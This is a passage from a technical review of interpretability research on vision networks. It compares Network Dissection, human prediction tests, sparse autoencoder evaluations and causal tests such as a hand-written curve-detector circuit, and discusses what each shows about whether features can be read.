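For the first layer, raters accepted 82% of the human phrases but only 37% of the automatic names. For units that detect textures, the figures were 68% and 26%. People could describe these units, but the labelled collection often had no suitable word.

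A unit can also get the wrong name from the list. People described one fourth-layer unit in the scene-trained AlexNet as detecting horizontal lines, but its automatic name was "crosswalk". Crosswalks contain parallel lines, so the overlap is real, but someone reading the name would expect no response to a window blind.

The Circuits researchers noticed the same thing in the fifth layer of InceptionV1. Many units there that looked like detectors for curves, boundaries or eyes had weak matches with other concepts, often objects that such an early layer could hardly recognise. One unit's best match was "cat", but it seemed to detect whiskers pointing to the left.

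Another experiment suggests that some object names in AlexNet's fifth layer are also too specific. The researchers continued training an ImageNet network on scenes. Of the 256 units, 139 kept their concept and 117 changed. The old and new concepts were similar in shape, texture or colour for 96 of those 117, but were similar types of object for only 13. For example, a unit that had matched white dogs came to match waterfalls. Perhaps it had detected a white texture all along, and the list had no label for that texture, only labels for objects that have it. However, training changes weights gradually, so a unit's new feature would probably resemble its old one in any case.

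### A count below 5%

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) found far fewer readable units in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For each unit, they used a generator network to make 100 images that strongly activated it, then showed the set to five or six people. The participants said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common, and named it if they could. The researchers told them to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture.

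| Layer | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 21.7% | 4.3% |
| First fully connected layer | 21.0% | 3.1% |
| Output layer | 71.2% | 59.3% |

Each unit in the output layer stands for one known class, yet only 59% of these units passed the test, so the test misses many units that do represent an object. If it missed object units in the last convolutional layer at the same rate, the corrected figure there would be about 7%, still far below 76%.

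The two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Bau and colleagues | Gale and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | scenes | mostly single objects and animals |
| What people saw | strongest-activating parts of photographs | images from a generator |
| What people judged | whether a given phrase was valid | whether the images shared a concrete thing |
| Colours and textures | counted | did not count |
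| Last convolutional layer | 76% | 4% |

Excluding colours and textures explains only part of the gap. In the scene-trained AlexNet, 135 of the 256 units (53%) in the last convolutional layer had an object or scene description. The difference between 53% and 4% must come from the training photographs, the generated images, the question or the pass mark. The studies differed in all of these, so comparing them cannot show how much each one matters.

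The number of matches probably depends partly on the training photographs. In the Network Dissection tests, networks trained on scenes had more detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, perhaps because a scene contains several objects that help identify it. The generated images may matter too. When people agreed on an object for a unit in the last convolutional layer, that object matched the photograph that activated the unit most in 34% of cases, compared with 95% in the output layer.

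### Hits and false alarms

Gale and colleagues also asked whether a unit reliably detects an object if the photographs that activate it most show that object. Of the 60 photographs that most strongly activated one unit in the first fully connected layer, 59 showed monarch butterflies. The unit therefore met the usual standard for a butterfly detector, which requires more than three quarters of the top photographs to show the same thing. But those 59 were only about 5% of the researchers' 1,241 photographs of monarch butterflies, and the unit's activation was 0 for 72 of the others.

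A lower threshold would catch more butterflies but also cause more false alarms. Gale and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised

informedness = recall + specificity − 1

Recall is the share of butterfly photographs above the threshold, and specificity is the share of other photographs below it. The unit's best score was 0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Yet at the threshold that gave this score, more than 99% of the photographs above it did not show butterflies.

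That last figure sounds worse than it is, because butterflies were very rare among the 721,536 photographs tested. Suppose a unit responded to every butterfly photograph and to only 5% of the others. It would respond to 1,241 butterfly photographs and about 36,000 others, so 97% of its responses would still be wrong. The real unit did not respond to 72 butterfly photographs, which is better evidence that "butterfly detector" is the wrong name. Gale and colleagues suggest that it detects some unknown feature more common in photographs of monarch butterflies than in other photographs.

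Gale and colleagues also examined the three units from GoogLeNet and VGG-16 with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus". None met the same standard for top photographs, so a unit can have a high overlap score even when its strongest responses are not mostly to the named object. They conclude that these networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers, but acknowledge that this depends on how reliable a detector has to be. Their evidence is against units that detect whole objects, and has little bearing on curve, fur or boundary detectors.

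### Names made of several concepts

Some units match no single concept well but match a combination of concepts. In 2020, Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas extended Network Dissection by joining its labels with "and", "or" and "not". Their search starts with the concepts that overlap best with a unit's mask, adds one concept at a time, and keeps the highest-scoring combinations.

One GoogLeNet unit, for example, responds to both horses and dogs. Suppose a unit like this has a mask of 400 pixels, and that horses and dogs cover 600 separate pixels each. If the mask shares 150 pixels with each animal, the scores are

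- horse: 150/(400 + 600 − 150) = 0.18
- dog: 150/(400 + 600 − 150) = 0.18
- horse or dog: 300/(400 + 1,200 − 300) = 0.23

The formula describes the unit better than either name alone and suggests a broader interpretation, such as four-legged animals. A formula with "not" can instead narrow the interpretation, for example to water that is not blue.

A formula can fit a unit very well even if the unit is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. For example, the formula could be "animal face or car body". Such formulas help people distinguish polysemantic units from units that detect one broad thing, but people still have to make the judgement.

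Longer formulas also fit better partly by chance. Allowing longer formulas can never lower the score of a search that keeps its best short one, and 1,197 concepts give more than 700,000 pairs joined by "or". A higher score is therefore convincing only if the formula also fits new pictures or the same search scores lower on random mixtures of the units.

### Do dictionary directions match better?

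Researchers have begun to run similar tests on the directions that sparse autoencoders find. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) used two sets of photographs, one labelled with 312 bird attributes, such as a striped breast, and the other with 80 kinds of everyday object. The autoencoders had between 128 and 4,096 directions and rebuilt the final activations of CLIP and DINOv2.

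They recorded only whether each direction was active for a photograph, and compared this with whether the photograph had the attribute. Their score, F1, combines precision, the share of active cases that have the attribute, with recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 photographs show a striped breast, and a direction is active for 80 photographs, including 60 of those 100. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.67. A direction that responded only to the five clearest examples would have a precision of 1 but an F1 of about 0.1. F1 therefore penalises the failure that Gale and colleagues found in the butterfly unit.

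One attribute may also be split across several directions, for example one for stripes and one for breasts. Klotz and colleagues therefore looked for small groups of directions, usually up to three, and counted a group as active if any of its members was. Groups consistently matched attributes better than single directions, but all the autoencoders scored well below linear classifiers trained on the same activations with the labels. The activations therefore contained information about the attributes that the dictionaries had not separated into readable directions.

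Even an autoencoder with random weights scored higher as its dictionary grew, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted its score from the trained autoencoder's. For one type of autoencoder on the everyday objects, with groups of up to ten members, the difference was 0.34 with 256 directions and 0.40 with 2,048. The trained directions clearly beat this baseline, which is the kind sceptics had asked for.

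A match can still come from things that often appear together. One direction that matched "sports ball" had four tennis scenes as its top photographs, one of which showed no ball. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of photographs that differed in one attribute, such as a plain or a striped belly. They scored the directions with

score = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Δ_add is the average change in the directions matched to the attribute that the edit adds, counting a switch on as 1 and a switch off as −1. Δ_rem is the same average for the directions matched to the attribute that the edit removes. If the "striped" directions switch on in 60% of pairs and the "plain" ones switch off in 50%, and none switch the other way, the score is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 out of a possible 2.

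Trained autoencoders did much better than untrained ones, which scored close to zero. Larger dictionaries often did worse on the edited photographs even when they matched the labels better. For Top-K autoencoders trained on CLIP's activations for birds, the match with the labels improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 directions, but the response to edits peaked at a small dictionary size and then fell sharply. The decline was milder for DINOv2. Some of the extra matches in large dictionaries therefore seem to depend on context rather than the attribute itself.

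In a blind check, people rejected about 11% of the bird edits that had passed an automatic filter. When an edit changed one attribute of a bird, the directions matched to other attributes also switched on or off in about 21% of cases, though faulty edits may have caused some of these changes.

Network Dissection looks for the best concept for each unit, but this study looks for the best directions for each concept, so it cannot show what share of directions are readable. It matches at most three directions to each of 312 attributes, so no more than 936 of the 4,096 directions (23%) could have a match. Klotz and colleagues suggest that some of the rest represent backgrounds or simple visual patterns that the labels do not cover.

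### Automatic scores that disagree

Labels are expensive, so many researchers use measures that do not need them. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compares several such measures across 27 combinations of autoencoder, image model and dataset. It also adapts the autointerpretability score from language models.

To compute the score, they divided each image into a 4×4 grid and had one model describe every square. A language model read the descriptions for five strongly activating images, along with the direction's activation in each square, and wrote a reading such as "green vegetation". It then used that reading to predict the activations in ten other images, five strongly activating and five random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

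The average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. In one test, shuffling the descriptions reduced the score to about zero, so the predictions depended on what the images showed. But a low score can also mean that the descriptions left out the relevant detail. For example, a description that mentions "brown feathers" may omit the angle of a stripe.

Two of the three types of autoencoder also used unusually many directions at a time. The basic type used about half of its 12,288 directions for each patch, and the Top-K type used about a fifth, or more than 2,400. The third type used at most 100 per patch and had the highest average scores. The low scores for the other two types are therefore weak evidence about dictionaries that use only a few directions at a time.

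Chiaburu and colleagues' main finding is that the measures do not agree. Neither the autointerpretability score nor the monosemanticity score, which is meant to show whether a direction responds to similar images, correlated strongly with any other measure. Three pairs of the remaining measures did correlate strongly, but two of those correlations had the opposite sign from what the researchers expected.

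The two scores also favour different sides when units are compared with directions. For the final layer of DINO on bird photographs, the dictionary directions had the better autointerpretability score (0.35 against 0.28 for the original units), but the units had the better monosemanticity score (0.06 against 0.05).

Part of this may come from the formula for the monosemanticity score:

MS = (1 / n(n − 1)) Σ aᵢ aⱼ sᵢⱼ

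The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different images. Here aᵢ is the direction's activation for image i, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and sᵢⱼ is the similarity of images i and j. A direction that is fully active for 10 nearly identical images out of 1,000, and inactive for the rest, scores 90/999,000, or about 0.0001. A direction that is almost fully active for all 1,000 images, with an average similarity of 0.3, scores nearly 0.3. The formula gives higher scores to directions that are active often, even if they are less selective, which may explain why it disagrees with other measures.

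Chiaburu and colleagues also checked the autointerpretability score against human judgement, in a very small user study with 16 valid participants and only two directions, one for branches and one for water. Across 14 images, the language model's scores correlated with the participants' scores at 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. Both directions were among the most active and had obvious names, so the study cannot show that the measure works for directions that are hard to describe.

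### What would settle the count

A convincing count would compare units, dictionary directions and random directions from the same layers of one network, all selected at random to avoid favouring the clearest cases. People would see photographs spanning each feature's full range of activation and describe the feature in their own words, including any shapes or edges. Other people would mark where each description applies in new photographs, and the researchers would check whether precision and recall met a standard they had set in advance.

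If most units passed, that would favour the layer-by-layer view. If dictionary directions passed much more often than both units and random directions, that would favour the view that readable features are directions. Even if most units and dictionary directions failed, some of those that failed might still be readable, as high-low frequency detectors were before anyone had described them.

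## Whether people can predict what a feature responds to

Researchers can test whether people predict a feature's responses without a list of concepts or any labelled pictures.

### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first such test on a network's intermediate units. They tested one unit of InceptionV1 at a time, averaging its activation over all positions to get a single number per image. One side of the screen showed nine images that excite the unit strongly, and the other showed nine that excite it weakly. In the middle were two new photographs, one from each extreme. Participants chose the one they thought would excite the unit more, and had a 50% chance of being right by guessing.

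In the first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 units. They were right 92% of the time with photographs as examples and 82% of the time with feature visualisations. With no examples, they did little better than chance. They were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with feature visualisations.

These percentages overstate people's understanding, because guesses are right half the time. If people recognise the answer in a share k of the trials and guess in the rest, they are right in k + (1 − k)/2 of all trials. By this estimate, they recognised the answer in 84% of trials with photographs and 64% with visualisations.

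The result surprised Borowski and colleagues because they had intended the photographs only as a simple baseline. Photographs may have an advantage because the test images are photographs too. The researchers answered that people mostly want to know how a unit behaves on photographs. That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether visualisations help more with other kinds of image.

A second experiment tested 80 units on 23 people, 13 of them without expertise, and varied the number of examples.

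| Examples | Photographs | Feature visualisations |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment | 92% | 82% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment | 91% | 72% |
| One strong, none weak, second experiment | 73% | 64% |

Experts did no better than other participants. The score for photographs hardly changed between experiments, but the score for visualisations fell by ten points under the same conditions, so the visualisation score seems to depend more on the choice of units and participants.

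Researchers had picked nine of the units in the first experiment for being easy to interpret. People did slightly better on these than on random units, but the difference was not significant. This weakens the sceptics' complaint that published examples are unrepresentative, although with nine hand-picked units and ten people, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

It is less clear what the participants had understood. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that people had chosen correctly and could not say why. Three participants said that the weakly activating images were important to their decisions. The researchers measured activations before the ReLU, where those images had strongly negative values, so participants could choose correctly by recognising a pattern that the network discards.

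The researchers also made the test as easy as they could. The strongly activating test photograph ranked between 91st and 110th out of 50,000, and the weakly activating one was among the bottom 20. They presented the scores as an upper limit on how much the examples help.

### Nine networks and no gain from scale

There were two reasons to expect larger networks to be easier for people to read. Networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's, so they might use more familiar features. A larger network also has more units, so it might need less superposition, the storing of several features in shared units.

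*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this with the same task on nine networks. They ranged in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. The others included a wider and a deeper convolutional network, a vision transformer and a ResNet-50 with robust training. Two networks were trained on 400 million captioned images, compared with about a million labelled images for the ordinary versions of the same designs.

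For each network, the researchers drew 84 units at random, choosing a layer first and then a unit within it, so that the large later layers would not dominate the sample. They recruited more than 1,900 people online and collected 133,310 responses on 767 units. They used only the 76,000 responses that passed their quality checks, which removed people who answered too fast, failed obvious questions or took part twice. Thirty people judged each unit.

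When people saw photographs as examples, their predictions were right about 80% of the time for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to read than InceptionV1, and the vision transformer and ConvNeXt were slightly harder. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but it had no visible relation to how well people predicted what their units responded to. The units of networks whose decisions were more like people's were no easier to predict.

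Feature visualisations helped less than photographs in all seven networks where the researchers tested them. The researchers left out the two transformers because they found no sound way to make visualisations for them. Visualisations scored significantly higher for the robustly trained network than for the ordinary ResNet-50. But photographs still helped far more with the robust network, so the clearer pictures that robust training produces do not make up for the weakness of the method.

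This is good evidence against a large benefit from scale, but it doesn't rule out a small one. When planning the study, Zimmermann and colleagues based the number of units on their judgement that a difference of ten percentage points would matter in practice. The networks also differ in several ways. ConvNeXt is larger than InceptionV1 and has a different design, so a loss from design could have cancelled a gain from size. The pairs with the same design but different training data are a cleaner comparison, and they show no gain either.

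People did not do significantly worse on later layers in any of the nine networks. In seven of them, the correlation between a layer's position and its score was between −0.16 and 0.28, and none of these values was significant. In the two networks trained on captions, later layers were easier to read, with correlations of 0.39 for the ResNet and 0.64 for the transformer. This may be because captions encourage features for things that people mention.

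Scores differed much more between individual units than between networks. Units that were easy with one kind of example were not always easy with the other, and in three of the seven networks the correlation between the two sets of scores was below 0.2. A low score can therefore mean that the examples failed to show what the unit responds to, even if other examples would have.

### When the test photographs are less extreme

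In the standard test, the strongly activating photograph ranked between 181st and 200th among the roughly 1.28 million in ImageNet's training set. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks, the ordinary ResNet-50 and the one trained on captions. They kept the same examples but used test photographs from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile.

Accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile and fell further at lower percentiles. For the ordinary ResNet-50, people's accuracy was close to chance in a harder test with feature visualisations. People did not reliably do well in the harder tests on units they had predicted well in the easy one, so a good score at the extreme is weak evidence of how well people understand the rest of a unit's range.

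The researchers describe the move to the 99th percentile as a small change, but it is large in terms of rank, because about 12,800 photographs would then excite the unit more than the test photograph does. Still, 99% of photographs fall at or below this level, so predictions that fail there would fail for nearly all ordinary images.

One could object that the harder test is unfair if a unit responds to dog fur at the top of its range and to something else further down, because examples from the top would not help people predict the lower responses. Zimmermann and colleagues checked 15 units of InceptionV1 and found that each unit's activations formed a single smooth hump, with no separate peaks for different behaviours. This is only weak evidence against such a change in behaviour, since a unit could respond to fur and to cars at overlapping strengths and still produce one hump. But if a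 unit does change its behaviour in this way, an interpretation based on its top images is incomplete, and it is fair for that interpretation to score lower on the harder test.

A photograph at the 85th percentile may not activate a selective unit at all after the ReLU (curve detector 3b:379 is active in only 11% of cases). People would then be comparing two photographs with negative values, which the ReLU sets to zero, so failure at this level may be unimportant to how the network works. The fall at the 99th percentile is harder to dismiss, and it supports the sceptics' view that top images make units look more readable than they are.

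### Replacing the participants with a program

Human tests are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues spent about $12,000 testing 767 units, and estimated that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore replaces the human participants with a program.

The program uses DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look, which its makers tuned to match human judgements. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a test photograph q and a set of examples E. For each of the two test photographs, the program calculates how much more it resembles the strongly activating examples E⁺ than the weakly activating ones E⁻:

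Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

The probability of a correct choice is then

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−α · [Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)]))

where q⁺ is the photograph that really does excite the unit more, q⁻ is the other one, and α sets how confident the program is. Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong examples and 0.3 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has 0.35 and 0.45. The bracket is then 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, and with α = 5 the probability is 0.88. The unit's score is the average over 20 such pairs.

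For units that people had already judged, the program's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.80. This is about as high as possible, because each human score averages only about 30 answers, and the resulting noise alone would limit the correlation to about 0.82.

The researchers also picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring untested units in InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, and gave them to 236 new participants. As they had predicted, people did better on the high-scoring units than on random ones, and worse on the low-scoring ones.

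They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Networks that classified images more accurately tended to have less readable units. The same trade-off appeared during training. A layer's width and position also affected its score. The nine-network study found no such link for photographs, but nine networks are too few to detect a modest trend.

The program reproduces people's scores by comparing only the overall look of the pictures, without identifying edges, fur or wheels or working out what the unit detects. The participants may have done much the same, choosing the photograph that looked more like the examples. If so, a high score means that a unit's top photographs resemble one another and differ from its bottom ones, but not that people know which part of the top photographs matters.

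*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes automatic measures of how clear a feature's common theme is and how many distinct meanings its examples have, and compares these measures with people's judgements. The measures start from a set of example images, so the choice of examples limits them too.

### Scoring points by elimination

All the prediction tests described so far used single units, although many researchers look for readable directions instead. *Choosing the Right Basis for Interpretability*, a 2024 study by Julien Colin and his colleagues, used a similar task to compare units with dictionary directions in convolutional networks. According to *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), the 2024 study found that testing units alone can hide differences between networks, because superposition affects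 some networks more than others. The nearly equal scores of the nine networks may therefore reflect their units more than their features.

Colin and colleagues also found a flaw in the test. If all the weakly activating examples show corn and one of the two test photographs does too, a participant can rule out that photograph without knowing anything about what activates the unit. To measure how much this helps, they replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These carry little information about the unit, so people should have scored 50%.

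They scored more, and by different amounts for the two networks:

| | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer (ViT-B/32) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with real examples, 2023 study | 83% | 80% |
| Correct with uninformative examples | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Gain from real examples | 23 points | 26 points |
| Gain as a share of the most possible | 57.5% | 56.9% |

The control scores, from 2,480 trials for ResNet-50 and 1,840 for the transformer, are both significantly above 50%. Colin and colleagues subtract each model's control score from its original score and conclude that the transformer is more readable, which reverses the earlier ranking.

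The reversal depends on how the correction is made. ResNet-50 has a higher baseline, so it has less room to improve. The last row of the table divides each gain by the distance from the baseline to 100%, and on this measure the two networks are almost equal. The control therefore shows that the older test cannot rank networks separated by a few points, but it does not show that the opposite ranking is correct.

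It is less of a problem for the finding that people can predict units at the extremes, since 80% and 83% are well above both baselines. But the earlier estimate of how often people recognise the answer is too high, because it assumed that people who do not recognise it are right only half the time.

### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants cannot solve by eliminating a wrong answer. In both, participants see a feature visualisation, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and a heat map of where the feature is active in each one. In the pointing task, they click where they expect the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the describing task, they write a short description of the feature and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

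The features were dictionary directions from the last layer of six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, had learned from labelled photographs. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, were the same size as ViT-B and were foundation models, general-purpose networks that people adapt to many tasks. For each of 559 photographs, the researchers chose the three directions that contributed most to a classifier's answer, which gave between 545 and 1,305 different directions per network. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

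The score for a click depends on how the feature's activity at that spot compares with the rest of the photograph. Let p be the share of pixels with activity no higher than at the clicked pixel, and let m be the same share for the photograph's average activity. Then

score = 0.5 · p/m, if p < m

score = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

If m is 0.7, a click on a pixel with p = 0.94 scores 0.9, and one with p = 0.35 scores 0.25.

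A CLIP model measured how well each description matched small crops around the spot where the feature was most active in each of the nine photographs. Descriptions of unrelated features scored about 0.19. A language model measured how closely different people's descriptions of the same feature agreed.

| Network | Learned from | Pointing (out of 100) | Fit of description | Agreement | Confidence |
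|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on pointing, fit and agreement. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although DINOv2 scored lowest on pointing and agreement.

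This is also a reason to be cautious about studies that measure only how clear a feature looks. For example, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares ways of making feature visualisations for 100 random dictionary directions. Four people and two AI models described the images and rated their clarity from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had made them. A new method, EnergyDPS, received better ratings than MACO, which Colin and colleagues used. Nobody predicted any activations, so the EnergyDPS images may look clearer without being more informative.

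The gap between supervised and foundation models is real for these six networks, but its cause is uncertain. ViT-S and ViT-B both learned from labels, yet on the pointing task ViT-S scored 5.7 points below ViT-B and almost the same as DINOv3 and CLIP. ViT-B was the only supervised network of the larger size, so the gap could come from something particular to it. The photographs and the classifier that selected the directions also came from ImageNet, which may favour networks trained to name objects.

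The size of the gap also depends on how the heat maps are made. The researchers rescored the same clicks using a second method of mapping where a feature is active. ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP.

The pointing task may also have a baseline problem, because someone who ignored the examples might often score above 0.5. People tend to click on the main object in a photograph, and many features are active there. A control with uninformative examples, like the one the researchers ran on the older test, would measure this effect.

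In the study's pilot, 80 single units of DINOv2 had an average score of 0.56, while the dictionary directions later had a median of 0.71. This suggests that people can read directions more easily, but the main experiment did not compare them with units and included only directions that mattered to the classifier. The pilot also may not have used exactly the same scoring.

### Does it help if a feature is active in one place?

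The best predictor of the scores was *locality*, the extent to which a feature's activity is concentrated in a small part of the image. Colin and colleagues measured it with

H = (√n − Σ|xᵢ| / √(Σxᵢ²)) / (√n − 1)

where n is the number of pixels in the heat map and xᵢ is the activity at pixel i. H is 0 if all pixels are equally active and 1 if only one is. With 100 pixels, of which four are equally active and the rest inactive, it is (10 − 2)/9 = 0.89.

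Across the six networks, locality correlated with pointing accuracy (0.91), the fit of the descriptions (0.99) and agreement (0.82). A plausible reason is that a feature active on one small spot gives people something definite to look at, such as an ear, while with a large region they have to guess what its parts have in common. DINOv3 fits this account, since its training encourages local features and people pointed to its features more accurately than to DINOv2's.

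The way clicks are scored does not seem to explain this link. A random click scores 0.75 − m/2 on average, which is 0.5 when m is 0.5 but only 0.35 when m is 0.8. When a few pixels are very active, the average lies above most of the others, so m is high. The scale therefore puts local features at a slight disadvantage, yet they still scored higher. The crops used to score descriptions might have favoured local features, but the ranking of the networks changed little when the researchers used whole photographs.

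The correlations are uncertain because each is based on only six networks. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.91 among six cases runs from about 0.4 to 0.99. The researchers also tested eleven properties of the networks against three scores each. If the properties and scores were unrelated, one or two of these 33 comparisons would be expected to pass the usual test of significance by chance. Seven passed, three of them for locality, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. However, properties that vary together across six networks are almost impossible to separate. How closely a network matched people's judgements of broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, predicted the scores nearly as well as locality did.

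H also does not depend on whether the active pixels are next to each other. Four active pixels in the four corners of the image would give the same 0.89 as four in a cluster. A second measure, which reflects how well the active pixels group together, correlated significantly only with agreement.

Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a similar effect among individual units in 2023 and found almost none. Within each of seven convolutional networks, the correlation between a unit's score and the local contrast of its activations was between −0.24 and 0.14. Both results can be right, because one compares whole networks and the other compares units within a network. But if locality itself made features easier to read, it should help within a network too. Comparing each direction's locality with its score would be a better test than adding a few more networks.

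Colin and colleagues also conclude that readability is independent of how well a network performs, because no correlation between the two was significant, but six networks are too few to support this. The correlation between pointing and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, with an interval from about −0.9 to 0.5, which includes both a strong trade-off and no relation. For image segmentation, all three correlations were negative and stronger. These results are compatible with the trade-off measured across 835 networks using the automatic score.

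### Edges, colours and a fairer test

These studies provide little evidence about the features that people find easiest to name. Borowski and colleagues started at InceptionV1's fourth layer, which left out the edge filters and colour contrasts in the first layer and the lines in the third. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues skipped the very first convolution layers because people can look at those filters directly. Colin and colleagues tested only the last layer.

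Averaging the activation over the whole image would also work poorly for early units. An edge detector's average depends on how much edge the photograph contains at the right angle, so a busy street scene can score higher than a photograph with one perfect edge. Someone who understood the unit completely could still choose wrongly. Small patches would be fairer, because people would then judge whether the feature is present at one position.

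With patches or drawings, researchers could vary one property at a time and ask people how the activation would change. For example, they could rotate an edge by ten degrees, swap its light and dark sides, or replace blue and yellow with greys of matching brightness. For first-layer units, anyone can calculate the right answer from the weights. If people shown examples failed even there, the problem would be the examples or the task, and researchers could learn little about features in deeper layers from poor scores on them.

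For deeper features, the test should remove shortcuts that let people answer correctly without knowing what the feature responds to. Researchers could leave out the weakly activating examples and choose pairs of photographs that an image-similarity program cannot distinguish. Two photographs of dogs on a lawn, for instance, might differ only in the texture of the fur. People would need to know which detail matters. Pairs from the whole range of activation would show how well people can predict weaker responses, and whether they can predict small differences as well as large ones.

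The result should be the gain over a baseline for the same feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this explanation utility:

utility = P(correct, with explanation) − P(correct, without explanation)

Suppose people choose correctly in 70% of trials for a unit and 65% for a dictionary direction, and the baselines are 60% and 50%. The direction has the lower score but the greater utility, because people beat the baseline by 15 points for the direction and 10 for the unit. Without baselines, researchers cannot tell whether directions are easier to predict than units or were only tested on easier pairs of photographs.

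## Whether a reading predicts the effect of changing the feature

People can predict when a feature will be active without knowing what the rest of the network does with it. Suppose a unit responds to plain blue, and later layers use it mainly as evidence against indoor scenes. Someone who could predict its activation perfectly might still wrongly expect removing it to make the network worse at recognising blue objects. A test that changes the feature is harder to pass because the reading has to be right about both what activates the feature and how that activation affects the rest of the network.

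*Curve Detectors* makes a causal claim, but only about the path from the image to the unit: curves excite the units, rather than something that tends to accompany curves. Testing the path from the unit to the network's answer requires a change inside the network. Researchers either remove a feature, which they call *ablation*, or add some of it, which they call *steering*:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of a layer's activations, v is the feature's direction and α is the amount added.

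If the layer-by-layer view is right, removing a unit should have the effect its reading implies, and people who understand a circuit should be able to rebuild it. If the readable features are directions, changing a direction should have a cleaner effect than changing a unit. If networks rely on patterns people do not recognise, removing every feature people can name should leave much of a network's performance intact. Sceptics of the methods expect readings based on top images to predict effects little better than rival readings do.

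A change that has no effect can also mislead. Suppose two units, a and b, both respond to a border between blue and yellow, and the next layers compute min(1, a + b). If both activations are 1, the result is 1. Removing just one unit leaves it at 1, while removing both lowers it to 0. Testing one unit at a time would therefore suggest that these borders don't affect the network's output.

### The hand-written curve circuit

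The Circuits researchers tested their account of curve detection by building their own curve detectors. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of units over five layers. The circuit has around 50,000 weights. According to the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research, one of the researchers set the weights without looking at the original network.

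Edge filters feed simple line detectors, which feed better line detectors and small curve detectors, and these feed the final curve detectors. At each step, the program places positive weights along the shape to be detected and rotates them for each orientation, the same pattern the researchers had found in InceptionV1. For example, if ten small curve detectors feed ten larger ones through filters five positions wide, one rule sets 10 × 10 × 25 = 2,500 weights. By the newsletter's estimate, this symmetry reduces what a person has to understand by a factor of about 50.

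*Curve Circuits* shows that detectors built from ideas about the weights match InceptionV1's own units on drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations. This is the strongest positive result for the layer-by-layer view, because vague or badly mistaken ideas would not have produced working detectors.

However, the match shows only that the recipe is enough to detect drawn curves. InceptionV1 may do more than follow this recipe, since two networks can produce the same output in different ways, as the two skull networks did. The newsletter also reports that the hand-written detectors, unlike the originals, work poorly when colour and texture change. Some of the weights that the recipe leaves out may therefore be important for detecting curves in photographs.

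A stricter test would put the hand-written units into InceptionV1 in place of the originals and measure

recovery = (accuracy with replacements − accuracy without the units) / (original accuracy − accuracy without the units)

*Image Model Interpretability*, a list of open research problems, includes the questions of how much performance hand-coded curve detectors can recover when they replace a network's own, and whether they can include colour. If accuracy were 69% originally, 66% without the curve detectors and 68% with the replacements, the recovery would be two thirds. A high recovery would show that later layers can use the replacements, though the original units might still work differently inside.

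In another example from Olah, removing InceptionV1's detector for a right-facing head and neck made the network misclassify animals facing right. The reading predicts which photographs the network should classify less accurately, so it could easily have failed. The important comparison is with animals facing left, where accuracy should fall much less.

### Deleting units from classifiers

Earlier studies tested the broader question of whether readable units are more important than unreadable ones. DeepMind (2018) described deleting a unit and measuring how much worse the network became at classifying images. Ari Morcos and his colleagues found that units selective for one class, such as cats, mattered no more to overall accuracy than units with no clear pattern.

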